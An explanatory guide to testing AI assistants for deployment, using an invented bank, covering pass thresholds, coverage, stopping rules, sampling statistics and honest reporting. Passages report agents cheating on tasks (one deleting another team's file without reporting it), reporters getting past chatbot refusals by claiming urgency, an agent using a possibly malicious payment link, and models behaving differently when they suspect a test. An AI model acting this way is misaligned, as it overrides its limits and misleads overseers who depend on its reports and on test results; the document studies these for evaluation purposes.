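A threshold is the result the assistant must reach to pass. IMDA advises organisations to set it before testing, so that nobody can change it to fit the score. If the bank learns that 6% of fee answers are wrong and only then decides that 7% is acceptable, passing is not evidence that the assistant is accurate enough.

The guide allows an organisation to tighten a threshold afterwards if the harms turn out worse than expected, or to loosen it with a proper justification, such as a new safeguard further along. That is sensible in principle, but a company that has just failed a test can nearly always find a justification. The evaluator should publish the original threshold, the new one and the reason for the change, and state whether the assistant would have passed under the original.

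Some failures are so serious that a single one should fail the assistant, however good its other results are. This rule is called a hard gate, and IMDA recommends it for severe or irreversible harm, such as illegal content or answers about self-harm. The bank would also apply it to leaks of another customer's data. Passing a hard gate shows that the assistant handled the known dangers on the list, but IMDA cautions that rare cases may still get through.

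For most other risks there is no obvious number, so IMDA suggests comparing the assistant with something else. Each comparison has a weakness:

- Human performance: if the bank's call-centre staff misquote 4% of fees, the assistant should do no worse. Somebody has to test the staff with the same questions, which companies seldom do.
- Similar products: the bank could aim for its competitors' average, but few companies publish comparable results, and the average may be bad.
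- The underlying model: the finished assistant should be at least as safe as the model inside it. This works for harmful content but not for leaks through the lookup tool.
- The previous version: this is easy to measure, but a terrible old assistant makes the new one look good.
- A quick trial: testers run a small sample and set the threshold from what they see. The assistant then helps to set its own pass mark, so this should be a last resort, and the trial questions should stay out of the main test.

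Litmus, a service built by Singapore's GovTech, combines an overall threshold with hard gates. Government agencies use it to test their AI applications with 1,600 prompts on security, specialised advice, undesirable content and political content. By default, an application must respond safely to 95% of the prompts, though an agency can change the figure. IMDA explains this threshold on the grounds that most likely users are harmless, few will attack persistently, and no application can resist every creative attack.

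If an agency runs each prompt once, a 95% threshold allows 80 unsafe answers out of 1,600, and these could all be on one topic. If the four topics had 400 prompts each, the application could pass while failing 20% of the prompts on specialised advice. Litmus partly guards against this by requiring investigation and a fix after any failure in a high-stakes case, such as harmful specialised advice or an answer that could mislead citizens, whatever the overall score. IMDA calls these cases hard gates, although requiring an investigation is milder than failing the application outright. The bank could copy this arrangement but should set a separate threshold for each risk.

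Thresholds are useful to customers only if customers can see them. IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a programme that matches companies with outside testers, expects participants to publish how they decided what counted as a good or bad result, but doesn't require them to publish the results. Customers can therefore learn what the threshold was, but may not learn whether the product met it.

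### Measuring coverage inside the model

The quality of the bank's 180 combinations depends on the people who listed them. In 2026, two research teams tried to measure coverage in ways that depend less on such a list. One looked inside the model, and the other looked for dangers that existing benchmarks had missed.

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores a test set using the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads each prompt. The researchers first give the model 100 harmful prompts on the subjects they want to test, record these numbers, and find the 64 main directions in which the numbers vary. Some directions roughly match a subject, such as weapons or self-harm. The researchers then run the test set and measure which directions its prompts activate, how strongly, and in which combinations. Six such measures make up the score.

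A good coverage score should rise when testers add something new and barely move when they add padding. The team checked this on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, using two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. They compared RACC with older measures, which track the activity of the model's individual units, or neurons.

| Change to the test set | Change in RACC | Change in older measures |
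|---|---|---|
| Added harmless prompts | +0.8% and +2.7% | +21.6% and +43.3% |
| Added reworded copies | +1.7% and +6.7% | +7.8% and +21.7% |
| Added attacks that had worked | +7.7% and +17.9% | +9.6% and +12.9% |
| Went from 2 to 10 categories of harm, still with 100 prompts | +52.2% (ORBench only) | +1.1% (ORBench only) |

A tester could raise the older scores considerably by adding harmless questions, but this would hardly affect RACC. The last row is the best evidence for the method because only the variety of the prompts increased, not their number.

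RACC still depends on which 100 harmful prompts someone chooses. When the test prompts came from entirely different categories, the score was 25% lower than when the categories matched, so testing for a danger missing from the original 100 may barely raise the score. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a bank that rents its model usually cannot get, and the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters. Even a perfect score would not cover the bank's document search and lookup tool, because RACC measures only the model. For now, RACC is more useful to a model's developer, who could use it to remove redundant prompts from a large test set.

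### Looking for what the benchmarks missed

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, study agents that use tools such as email or bank transfers. They ask what an agent could still do wrong if its developer had learned everything that a benchmark can teach. Their method, SafeAudit, has four steps:

1. A language model reads each case in the benchmark and writes a rule that would have prevented the unsafe action. The researchers reduce these to a short list.
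2. Another prompt has a model work out realistic sequences of tool use that could go wrong, and turn them into new test cases with different users and situations.
3. The researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and rerun the cases that are still unsafe.
4. The cases that remain unsafe under all the rules count as uncovered.

Under this method, a case counts as new only if preventing it requires a rule that the benchmark did not supply. This avoids arguments about whether two differently worded cases are really the same. In one failure, a user asked an agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from another email, which may have been malicious.

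The team tested three benchmarks in four settings each, with 500 new cases per setting. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, between 12.8% and 78.0% of the new cases were not covered. Newer models did better in a further test with five settings. In the banking setting, the share not covered was 6.6% for GPT-5, 10.8% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 37.2% for Qwen3-32B.

The paper's summary reports an uncovered share of more than 20%, but all four settings of one benchmark, AgentHarm, stayed below 20% for each of the three original models. The percentage is a share of the cases that SafeAudit wrote, so 6.6% does not mean that the benchmark covers 93.4% of all dangers. It also partly measures how well a model applies rules to new situations, since the same rules left far fewer unsafe cases with GPT-5 than with Qwen.

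The results also depend on the grader. When GPT-4.1 replaced the usual grader, the share of uncovered cases for GPT-4o-mini in the email setting fell from 56.4% to 45.8%. SafeAudit still found more uncovered cases than the simpler method it was compared with, so the gaps are probably real even if their size is uncertain.

The bank's evaluator can use the idea without the software. They can turn every failure from last year's tests into a rule, add the rules to a test copy of the assistant, and have people who did not write the old tests look for new failures. If these people quickly find many, last year's tests were too narrow.

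### When to stop

It is better to stop testing when it has almost stopped finding new kinds of failure than when the money runs out, which is what testers commonly do. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a way to measure this from ecologists, who face a similar problem when they count insect species in a rainforest. They can't know how many species they have missed, but if they caught many species only once, there are probably plenty left to find.

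The calculation is short:

chance that the next test shows something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of tests

Suppose the bank's evaluator draws questions at random from a large, realistic collection. After 2,000 answers there are 60 failures of 14 kinds, 6 of which have appeared only once. The chance that the next answer shows a new kind of failure is about 6 / 2,000, or 0.3%. If customers ask similar questions, about 3,000 of every million answers would show a kind of failure the test had not found. After 4,000 answers there are 17 kinds, 2 of which have appeared only once, and the estimate has dropped to 0.05%. An evaluator who had decided beforehand to stop below 0.1% would stop here. A sensible rule would also require further testing after any new severe failure, whatever the estimate.

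How much testing is enough depends on what counts as one kind of failure. An evaluator who counts all wrong fees as one kind will soon stop finding new kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be, using data from wearable motion sensors and hospital admissions. Dividing the sensor data finely enough to reflect everyday use put about 95% of it in categories with fewer than five examples. The same arithmetic applies to assistants, although the data are unrelated to them. The bank's evaluator could use SafeAudit's definition, which treats two failures as the same kind if one repair would prevent both. The definition must stay fixed during the test.

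The formula also assumes that testers keep drawing questions in the same way, which red teamers don't do. Böhme tried the method on a tool that also breaks this assumption, because it searches for software faults by choosing new inputs partly based on what it has already found. Over a combined 8.2 months of testing on six programs, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing went on. But human testers, unlike that tool, get tired and can run out of ideas. That may be what has happened if two people have attacked the bank's assistant for a week and found nothing new since Wednesday. The evaluator should bring in someone with a different background before concluding that few failures are left.

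Critics can object that these percentages are illusory because people can say anything to an assistant, in any order and at any length. The number of possible conversations is unknown, so nobody can tell whether a set of tests covers 80% of them.

The objection is right about coverage of all conversations, which no evaluator should claim. It does not apply to a stated list, because readers can check the claim "we tested all 180 combinations in our plan" and can criticise the plan if it leaves out, say, children or customers who mix Polish and English. The stopping rule also avoids the problem, because Böhme estimates only how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of failure and makes no assumption about how many kinds exist. Chen and colleagues likewise accept that the possible unsafe interactions are unbounded. They plot how the uncovered share changes as they add cases, and in their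 tests it rose at first and then levelled off.

Neither reply fully answers the objection. The estimate applies to questions like those the evaluator has been asking, and a levelled-off curve may show only that one method has stopped finding anything new. A fraudster may try something the evaluator hasn't tested. If the bank's budget runs out while the estimate is still 0.3%, the evaluator should report that figure and say that testing stopped because the money ran out.

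## What test results show about real use

Once testing ends, the bank will want to tell its customers what to expect. Suppose the evaluator sent the assistant 300 requests for other people's data and found no leaks. The bank would like to conclude that leaks will be rare in its million conversations a month. This follows only if five premises hold:

1. The evaluator tested the system that customers use.
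2. The test inputs represent real use, or the evaluator knows how they differ from it.
3. The graders marked the answers correctly.
4. There were enough independent inputs.
5. The assistant behaves the same in a test as it does with customers.

If one of them is false, the assistant may still be excellent, but the result supports a narrower claim than the bank wants to make.

### Testing the system that customers use

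A dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026 shows how much can depend on how testers connect to an assistant. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a test of seven AI services on common voter questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a total of 151,872 answers by late October, covering 63 contested races. Accuracy differed substantially between services, and there were significant gaps between English and Spanish answers.

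Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a report of the October results by NPR, the US public broadcaster. Of the answers about voting logistics, such as deadlines, 13.9% were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

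Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because IFPG had done part of its research through an API, which lets a program send questions to a model without going through the website. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and website answers and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is plausible because its website gives Claude default instructions, which the company had recently changed to improve replies to people who want voting advice. But instructions about voting advice would not necessarily correct a wrong deadline. IFPG's comparison is the right way to settle the matter, although "comparable" means little without the counts. If IFPG had found 33 errors in 100 answers through the API and 30 in 100 on the website, the difference could be due to chance, but the website could also be as much as 16 percentage points more accurate.

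In 2024, about 50 experts tested five models through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. The testers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. According to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information*, Meta objected that Llama 2 was a model for developers, and that its public assistant, Meta AI, had directed the testers to authoritative information when they tried the same prompts.

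The right system to test depends on whose use the claim is about. Most voters use a website or an app, so testers who want to know what voters see should test those. The invented bank connects to its supplier's model through an API and adds its own instructions and filters. The safeguards on the supplier's website would not protect the bank's customers, so an API test might be more relevant to the bank than a website test.

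The system can also change after the test. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, so the one-in-four figure from October may already be out of date.

### Asking what customers would ask

Test questions can lack construct validity or external validity. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines both terms in *Best Practice*, its guide for outside evaluators. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and external validity is whether the results carry over from test conditions to real ones.

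A multiple-choice test on the bank's fees would have poor construct validity. It would show that the assistant can recognise the right fee among four, whereas customers need it to state the fee without being given options. The 300 requests for other people's data have a similar weakness if the bank calls them a test of "privacy", because they do not measure how long the bank keeps phone transcripts.

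Such problems are common in published benchmarks. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences, many of them meant to measure abstract qualities such as safety or reasoning. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined these qualities, chose tasks and scored answers, which undermined the claims based on the scores. Only about 16% of the benchmarks included statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The review did not cover commercial evaluations of deployed assistants, but an evaluation that reuses a benchmark from this literature will have the same weaknesses as the benchmark.

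The International Network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose a test, list what they leave out, and measure distinct parts separately. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. Like the Network's advice, the guide starts with defining objectives and selecting benchmarks. Its other two groups of practices cover running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

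NPR ran its own smaller test, in which reporters used three voter profiles from New York and asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for. All five declined at first. The reporters got past most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI objected that the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

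Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% people asked whom or what to vote for. Only Anthropic can count awkward requests like these, and it has an interest in showing that they are rare.

These figures limit what NPR's test can show about voters in general. The failures still matter, because an assistant with a rule against recommending candidates should follow it even with the few people who push for a recommendation. Even 0.01% of the invented bank's conversations would be 100 a month.

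Real use also changes over time. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude's website and app on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in the earlier sample. People were also much more likely to want help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races. A test matched to the earlier week would not have reflected use on Election Day, when wrong answers mattered most.

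If the evaluator knows how the test differs from real use, simple arithmetic can correct for part of the difference:

expected failure rate = sum of (share of conversations on a subject × failure rate on that subject)

The table applies this to an invented test that gave three subjects equal space. The last column shows a scenario in which criminals have stolen card details from a large shop and worried customers are contacting the bank.

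| Subject | Failure rate in the test | Share of the test | Share of an ordinary month | Share after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | 1% | 33.3% | 70% | 30% |
| Disputed payments | 6% | 33.3% | 25% | 65% |
| Accounts of people who have died | 20% | 33.3% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected failure rate | | 9% | 3.2% | 5.2% |

The assistant is the same in all three columns. The raw test result of 9% would alarm the bank unnecessarily, but 3.2% would be too low for the month after the theft, when about 20,000 more conversations in a million would go wrong. The correction works only if the test questions on each subject resemble what customers ask about it. Changing the weights cannot correct for questions that testers wrote to be unusually hard.

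### What the graders counted

In the voting test, the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Of the answers, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. The smaller figure is the relevant one for judging how often an assistant's answers could harm voters.

The earlier correction for a grader's mistakes requires a sample that people have checked. Without one, an evaluator who knows whether the grader overcounts or undercounts can still treat the result as an upper or lower limit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to detect cheating by AI models in its tests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, staff revised this grader several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how many cases it missed. They treat the resulting rates as lower bounds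 because the grader may still overlook some cheating. The bank could use a lower bound to show that leaks occur, but not to show that they are rare.

Automated grading can also weaken construct validity. The International Network warns that it encourages evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score. A machine can easily check whether the bank's assistant mentioned a €3 fee, but it is much harder to check whether a customer would understand when the fee applies.

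### How many failures a clean test can miss

Even perfect grading leaves the uncertainty that comes from testing a sample. Evaluators usually express it as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the whole test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true failure rate. The simplest formula is:

failure rate ± 1.96 × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate) / number of inputs)

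For the 18 wrong answers among 600 fee questions, the formula gives a failure rate of 3% ± 1.4 percentage points, or 1.6% to 4.4%. With 1 wrong answer among 33, the failure rate is also about 3%, but the formula gives a range from below zero to 9%. A failure rate can't be negative, so evaluators need a better method for small samples or rare failures. One such method, the Wilson interval, gives about 0.5% to 15% for the smaller sample.

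The simple formula breaks down completely when there are no failures, because it then gives 0% ± 0, as if 300 clean answers had proved perfection. Instead, the evaluator can ask how high the true failure rate could be before a clean result became implausible. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Rates above 1% would make the result even less likely, so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The same reasoning gives the rule of three for any reasonably large test without failures:

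upper limit ≈ 3 / number of independent inputs

| Inputs, all without a failure | Upper limit | Failures in a million similar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | up to 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | up to 1 |

If every one of the bank's million monthly conversations contained a request like those in the test, the clean result would be compatible with anywhere from zero to 10,000 leaks a month. If only one in a thousand did, the upper limit would fall to about 10. Without data on real use, the bank cannot tell which limit applies.

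### Why repeating a prompt is not new evidence

The rule of three requires independent inputs. Suppose the bank's 300 answers came from 60 prompts that the evaluator ran five times each. If the assistant always handles a given prompt the same way, the four extra runs add no information. The evaluator then has only 60 independent inputs, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 5%.

Most assistants lie somewhere between perfect repetition and complete independence. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if the runs of a prompt are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result:

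effective number of inputs = prompts × runs / (1 + (runs − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers count as 300 / 3 = 100 independent inputs, and the upper limit is roughly 3%. Running each prompt a thousand times would raise the effective number only to about 120. If a test has no failures, every run has the same result and the evaluator cannot estimate the correlation. It is then safest to count prompts rather than answers. The same caution applies to 300 prompts that differ only in the customer's name.

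In December 2026, Gray Swan, the company behind the prompt injection competition, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of safety results for advanced models. It includes a public test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

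Claude Opus 5.5 had an average cheating rate of 4.1% across the 25 scenarios, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An agent that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would an agent that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. Repeating the scenarios more times would help distinguish these two agents, but it would not show what either would do in a new scenario. Even an agent that never cheated in any of the 25 might cheat in up to about 11% of similar scenarios, assuming the 25 are a random sample of all such scenarios.

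The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is too wide to rank it reliably against models with similar scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% is just below that interval, but Astra's score is also uncertain. Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) scored so much higher that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

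### Separating hard questions from inconsistent answers

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (published as NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) developed a more thorough way to handle repeated questions. They distinguish benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions).

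Suppose the bank's assistant always answers 90 of 100 fee questions correctly and always gets the other 10 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, and rerunning the test would not change that. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain, because it might get 5 or 15 wrong on another 100 questions. Treating the 100 questions as a random sample gives a range of roughly 84% to 96%. This range is more relevant to customers than the exact benchmark score because they will ask their own questions.

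NIST's *New Report* notes that evaluators often publish a single accuracy figure without explaining whether it means accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on similar questions in general. This can change a conclusion, because two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have long used. In its simplest form, such a model combines the ability of the AI with the difficulty of the question:

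ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, and the left side converts it to a scale with no upper or lower limit. An AI with an ability of 3 has a 95% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 73% chance for one of difficulty 2. The evaluator estimates the abilities from the results and treats the difficulties as draws from a bell-shaped curve that represents the wider set of similar questions.

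The researchers tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gave about the same accuracy figures as simple averages, usually with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty curve, and evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

The method also separates two sources of failure, hard questions and inconsistent answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, but their results varied more between questions. If the bank's failures follow the table pattern, the evaluator should look for the questions that cause trouble and write more questions. If they follow the fallacy pattern, the evaluator will learn more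 by repeating the same questions.

Estimates of difficulty can also expose flaws in the test. A question that every model gets wrong is worth checking in case the answer key is wrong. On a set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for AI models. An evaluator who relies on intuition to pick hard questions for the bank's assistant may therefore pick the wrong ones.

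A bank that tests one assistant on 100 questions has much less data than NIST had, and a narrower interval would not make its questions more realistic. Generalized accuracy covers questions similar to those in the test, and customers may ask different ones.

### How many inputs it takes to notice a change

Noticing that an assistant has become worse takes more inputs than many evaluators would expect. Suppose the bank's true failure rate doubles from 2% to 4% after an update. The evaluator tests before and after, and wants at most a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the doubling (the power). The number of independent inputs for each round is about:

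(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. Two rounds would use 2,280 of the 3,000 answers in the bank's earlier budget and cover only one kind of failure.

With 300 inputs per round, the evaluator would expect about 6 failures before the update and 12 after it. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the evaluator would detect the doubling only about 30% of the time. The evaluator could truthfully report "no significant change", but that would be very weak evidence that the failure rate had stayed the same. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 inputs per round.

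Asking the same questions in both rounds usually reduces these numbers, because a question that is hard for the old version tends to be hard for the new one too. This works only if the bank's staff have not seen the questions between rounds.

### When the assistant suspects a test

A model that recognises a test could behave better in it than it does with customers. Models sometimes write that they may be in a test, although nobody has told them so. This does not prove that a result is misleading, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Testers can check this by comparing how the model behaves when it expresses suspicion and when it does not. If it expresses suspicion nearly every time, though, they have few other cases for comparison, and those cases might differ in other ways too. Because a model can also suspect a test without writing so, a lack of written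 suspicion is only weak evidence that it had none.

Whether the assistant suspects it is being tested matters less for most of the bank's tests. A question about the fee for withdrawing cash in Spain looks the same whether it comes from a customer or a tester, and an assistant with the wrong fee schedule cannot get the answer right by being more careful. Suspicion matters more when the assistant has to decide whether to do something, such as give an address to someone who claims to be from the fraud team.

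The bank's evaluator can test for the effect by giving the assistant two versions of the same requests. In one, the customer is called Test User 7, has a balance of exactly €1,000,000 and joined the bank yesterday. In the other, the fictitious customer has an ordinary name, an untidy list of payments and a few typing mistakes. If the assistant breaks its rules in 1% of the artificial conversations and 4% of the realistic ones, its good behaviour may depend on signs of a test. Detecting this difference takes about 420 requests of each kind, at the same significance level and power as before. If there is no difference, the assistant may be unaffected by signs of a test, or it may have detected them in both versions, so the evaluator should also compare the results with a small sample of real conversations.

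### Claims that survive a false premise

If a premise turns out to be false, the bank can keep its 300 clean answers. The table shows what it could still claim from them.

| False premise | What the bank can no longer claim | What it can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use the system that the evaluator tested | The live assistant rarely leaks data | The tested version, with its settings at the time, leaked nothing in 300 requests |
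| The inputs represent real use | Few customers will see a leak | The assistant withstood the kinds of request on the list |
| The grading is right | There were no leaks | The graders noticed none, and others can regrade the saved answers |
| There were 300 independent inputs | The leak rate is at most about 1% | The rate is at most about 5%, if the answers came from 60 independent prompts |
| The assistant behaves the same when tested | It will refuse such requests from real attackers | It is able to refuse them |

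A failure found in testing is harder to dismiss than a clean result. A saved conversation in which the assistant reveals a real customer's address still counts against the tested version, even if the request was bizarre, the sample was tiny and the model treated the conversation as a likely test. Only a grading mistake, such as counting an invented address as real, would overturn that finding.

Comparisons between assistants can also remain valid if the problem affects them all equally. If the questions in the voting test were somewhat harder than those voters ask, all seven services would look worse, but their order might hardly change. But missing safeguards could affect Claude more than the others and move it down the ranking.

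If Anthropic's objection is right, Claude's one-in-three error rate should still worry developers who use the API to build services for voters. But the rate would not show that one in three voters who ask Claude about voting gets a wrong answer. To show that, IFPG would need results from the website and app that voters use, with each question weighted by how often voters ask it.

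## Reporting results to customers

A customer of the invented bank has to decide whether to rely on the fee the assistant quotes before a trip, whether to tell it about their debts, and when to wait for a member of staff instead. A company that wants to buy an assistant faces the same decision on a larger scale. Being told that the assistant "passed independent testing" doesn't help either of them much, because they still don't know what the testers tried, how often the assistant failed or whether anyone has changed it since.

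Each question a customer might ask takes particular facts to answer:

| Customer's question | Facts that answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this the assistant I use? | Product, version, settings, languages, channels and test dates |
| Could the bank have influenced the result? | Who chose and paid the tester, who wrote the questions, who could change the report |
| How much could the tester see? | Access to filters, logs and staff, and any access that someone refused |
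| Did they test what worries me? | Risks included, risks left out and the reasons |
| How often does it fail? | Failures, number tested and confidence interval |
| Is that good enough? | The threshold and when the bank set it |
| What is the worst that happened? | Every severe failure, even if it happened only once |
| Has anyone fixed it? | Repairs, results of the retest and problems that remain |
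| Is this still true? | Validity conditions and an expiry date |

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to give their reasoning, their reservations and the AI Assurance Level at which they worked, and to explain every exclusion. These explanations help customers interpret gaps in a report. For example, if a report doesn't cover how the model supplier stores conversations, the budget may have run out or the supplier may have refused access, and a refusal should worry a customer more.

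### Two statements from the same results

Suppose the evaluator has finished testing, and the bank's marketing department proposes this announcement:

> Independent experts ran more than 3,000 tests on our assistant, and it passed 98% of them. In the latest round, it always protected customers' data and told callers that it was an AI.

The evaluator proposes a longer one:

> A testing firm that we chose and paid tested version 4.2 of our assistant from 5 to 23 October 2026, in English, Spanish and Polish, in the app, on the website and by phone. The firm used the live assistant's settings and wrote its own questions. It could inspect our filters and logs but not our model supplier's systems. We could correct factual errors in its report but not change its conclusions. The assistant got 18 of 600 questions about fees wrong (3%). For similar questions, the true rate is probably between 1.6%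 and 4.4%. We had set a limit of 4% before the tests. The assistant failed the privacy test, in which a single leak meant failure, because it revealed details of fictitious customers in 9 of 2,000 answers. We removed the folder that caused the leaks. The firm then found none in 300 new requests, and we confirmed from our logs that the assistant no longer receives those files. In 20 of 180 conversations, all on our Polish phone line, the assistant did not say that it is an AI. We changed the greeting, and callers heard the notice in all 60 new calls. Two professional testers made the assistant break a rule in 6 of 40 attack scenarios (15%), with up to 100 attempts at each. The assistant cannot move money. We also keep phone transcripts for 90 days, although we had promised 30. We have not yet fixed either of these last two problems. We did not pay for a test of whether the assistant serves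 all customers equally well. You are now using version 4.3, which includes the repairs, but the firm has not repeated the fee and attack tests on it. These results expire on 31 January 2027, or sooner if we change the model, its instructions, its documents or its tools. If a fee matters to you, you can check it in the fee schedule or with a member of staff.

Everything in the marketing department's version is accurate. The evaluator ran 3,180 tests, counting each attack scenario as one, and the assistant passed 3,127. But 2,000 of those tests were privacy questions, which the assistant seldom failed. Asking 20,000 privacy questions instead would have raised the overall pass rate above 99% at the same leak rate, without making the assistant any better. The "latest round" was the 360 tests that checked the two repairs, so readers cannot tell that the assistant had leaked data in the previous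 round.

The evaluator's version also needs careful reading. The assistant leaked data in 0.45% of the original answers. Even if the repair had done nothing, a retest of 300 similar requests would have had about a one in four chance of finding no leaks, so the clean retest is weak evidence on its own that the repair worked. The logs are better evidence because they show that the files no longer reach the model. The assistant met the 4% limit on wrong fees in the test, but the interval extends above 4%, so the bank can't promise that customers will get a wrong fee less than 4% of the time.

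### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

A company can also get into legal trouble for advertising a percentage without good evidence. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Workado had said that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing effectively.

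The FTC called the 98% claim false, misleading or unsubstantiated. On the last of these grounds, a company that publishes test results can be at fault for lacking evidence, even if nobody proves the number wrong.

The FTC issued its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Under the order, Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more. The FTC drafted the letter to customers, which includes the sentence "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." CyberScoop reports that Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing.

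Because the case ended in a settlement, it did not establish how much evidence is enough. In a note on the proposed order, *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the standard to require information about a model's testing and training, but described it as still developing. The order binds only Workado, but its requirements would be a sensible rule for the invented bank. A 97% success rate on fee questions would not support advertising a "97% accurate assistant", since customers also ask about stolen cards and disputed payments. An October test would not be good evidence for a March advertisement if the bank had replaced the model in January.

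### Shorter forms and what they leave out

Many companies would rather show customers a certificate or a grade than a page of findings. These are quicker to read, but each leaves out different facts:

| Form | What the reader learns | What the reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate, such as AIUC-1 or UL 3115 | A named product met a set of requirements | Failure rates, and what went wrong before the repairs |
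| Letter grade, such as RiskRubric's | How a model compares with others overall | Which weakness lowered the grade, or which one the average concealed |
| Five-step grade, such as AILuminate's | Whether a system gives harmful answers more or less often than a reference | The actual failure rate, and failures in long conversations |
| Full report | Methods, evidence and reasoning | In principle little, but few customers will get it or finish it |
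| Public summary with a confidential annex | The main findings | Whether the evidence in the annex supports them |

A certificate or grade works well for narrowing the list when a company has forty suppliers to compare, but it is a poor basis for the final choice unless the company can also get the underlying report.

### How an AIUC-1 audit works

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, launched in 2025 by a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Its more than 50 controls cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), written by the first auditing firm that AIUC authorised, describes the process:

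1. The company decides which agents to include. AIUC gathers evidence and looks for gaps in its policies, documents and safeguards.
2. AIUC works with the company to close the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks, made-up answers and unsafe use of tools.
4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

The auditor's report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate, according to Sensiba, another firm that does these audits. Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that the whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, but only if technical testing takes place at least every three months. AIUC also updates the standard quarterly, so two certificates issued in the same year may be based on different versions.

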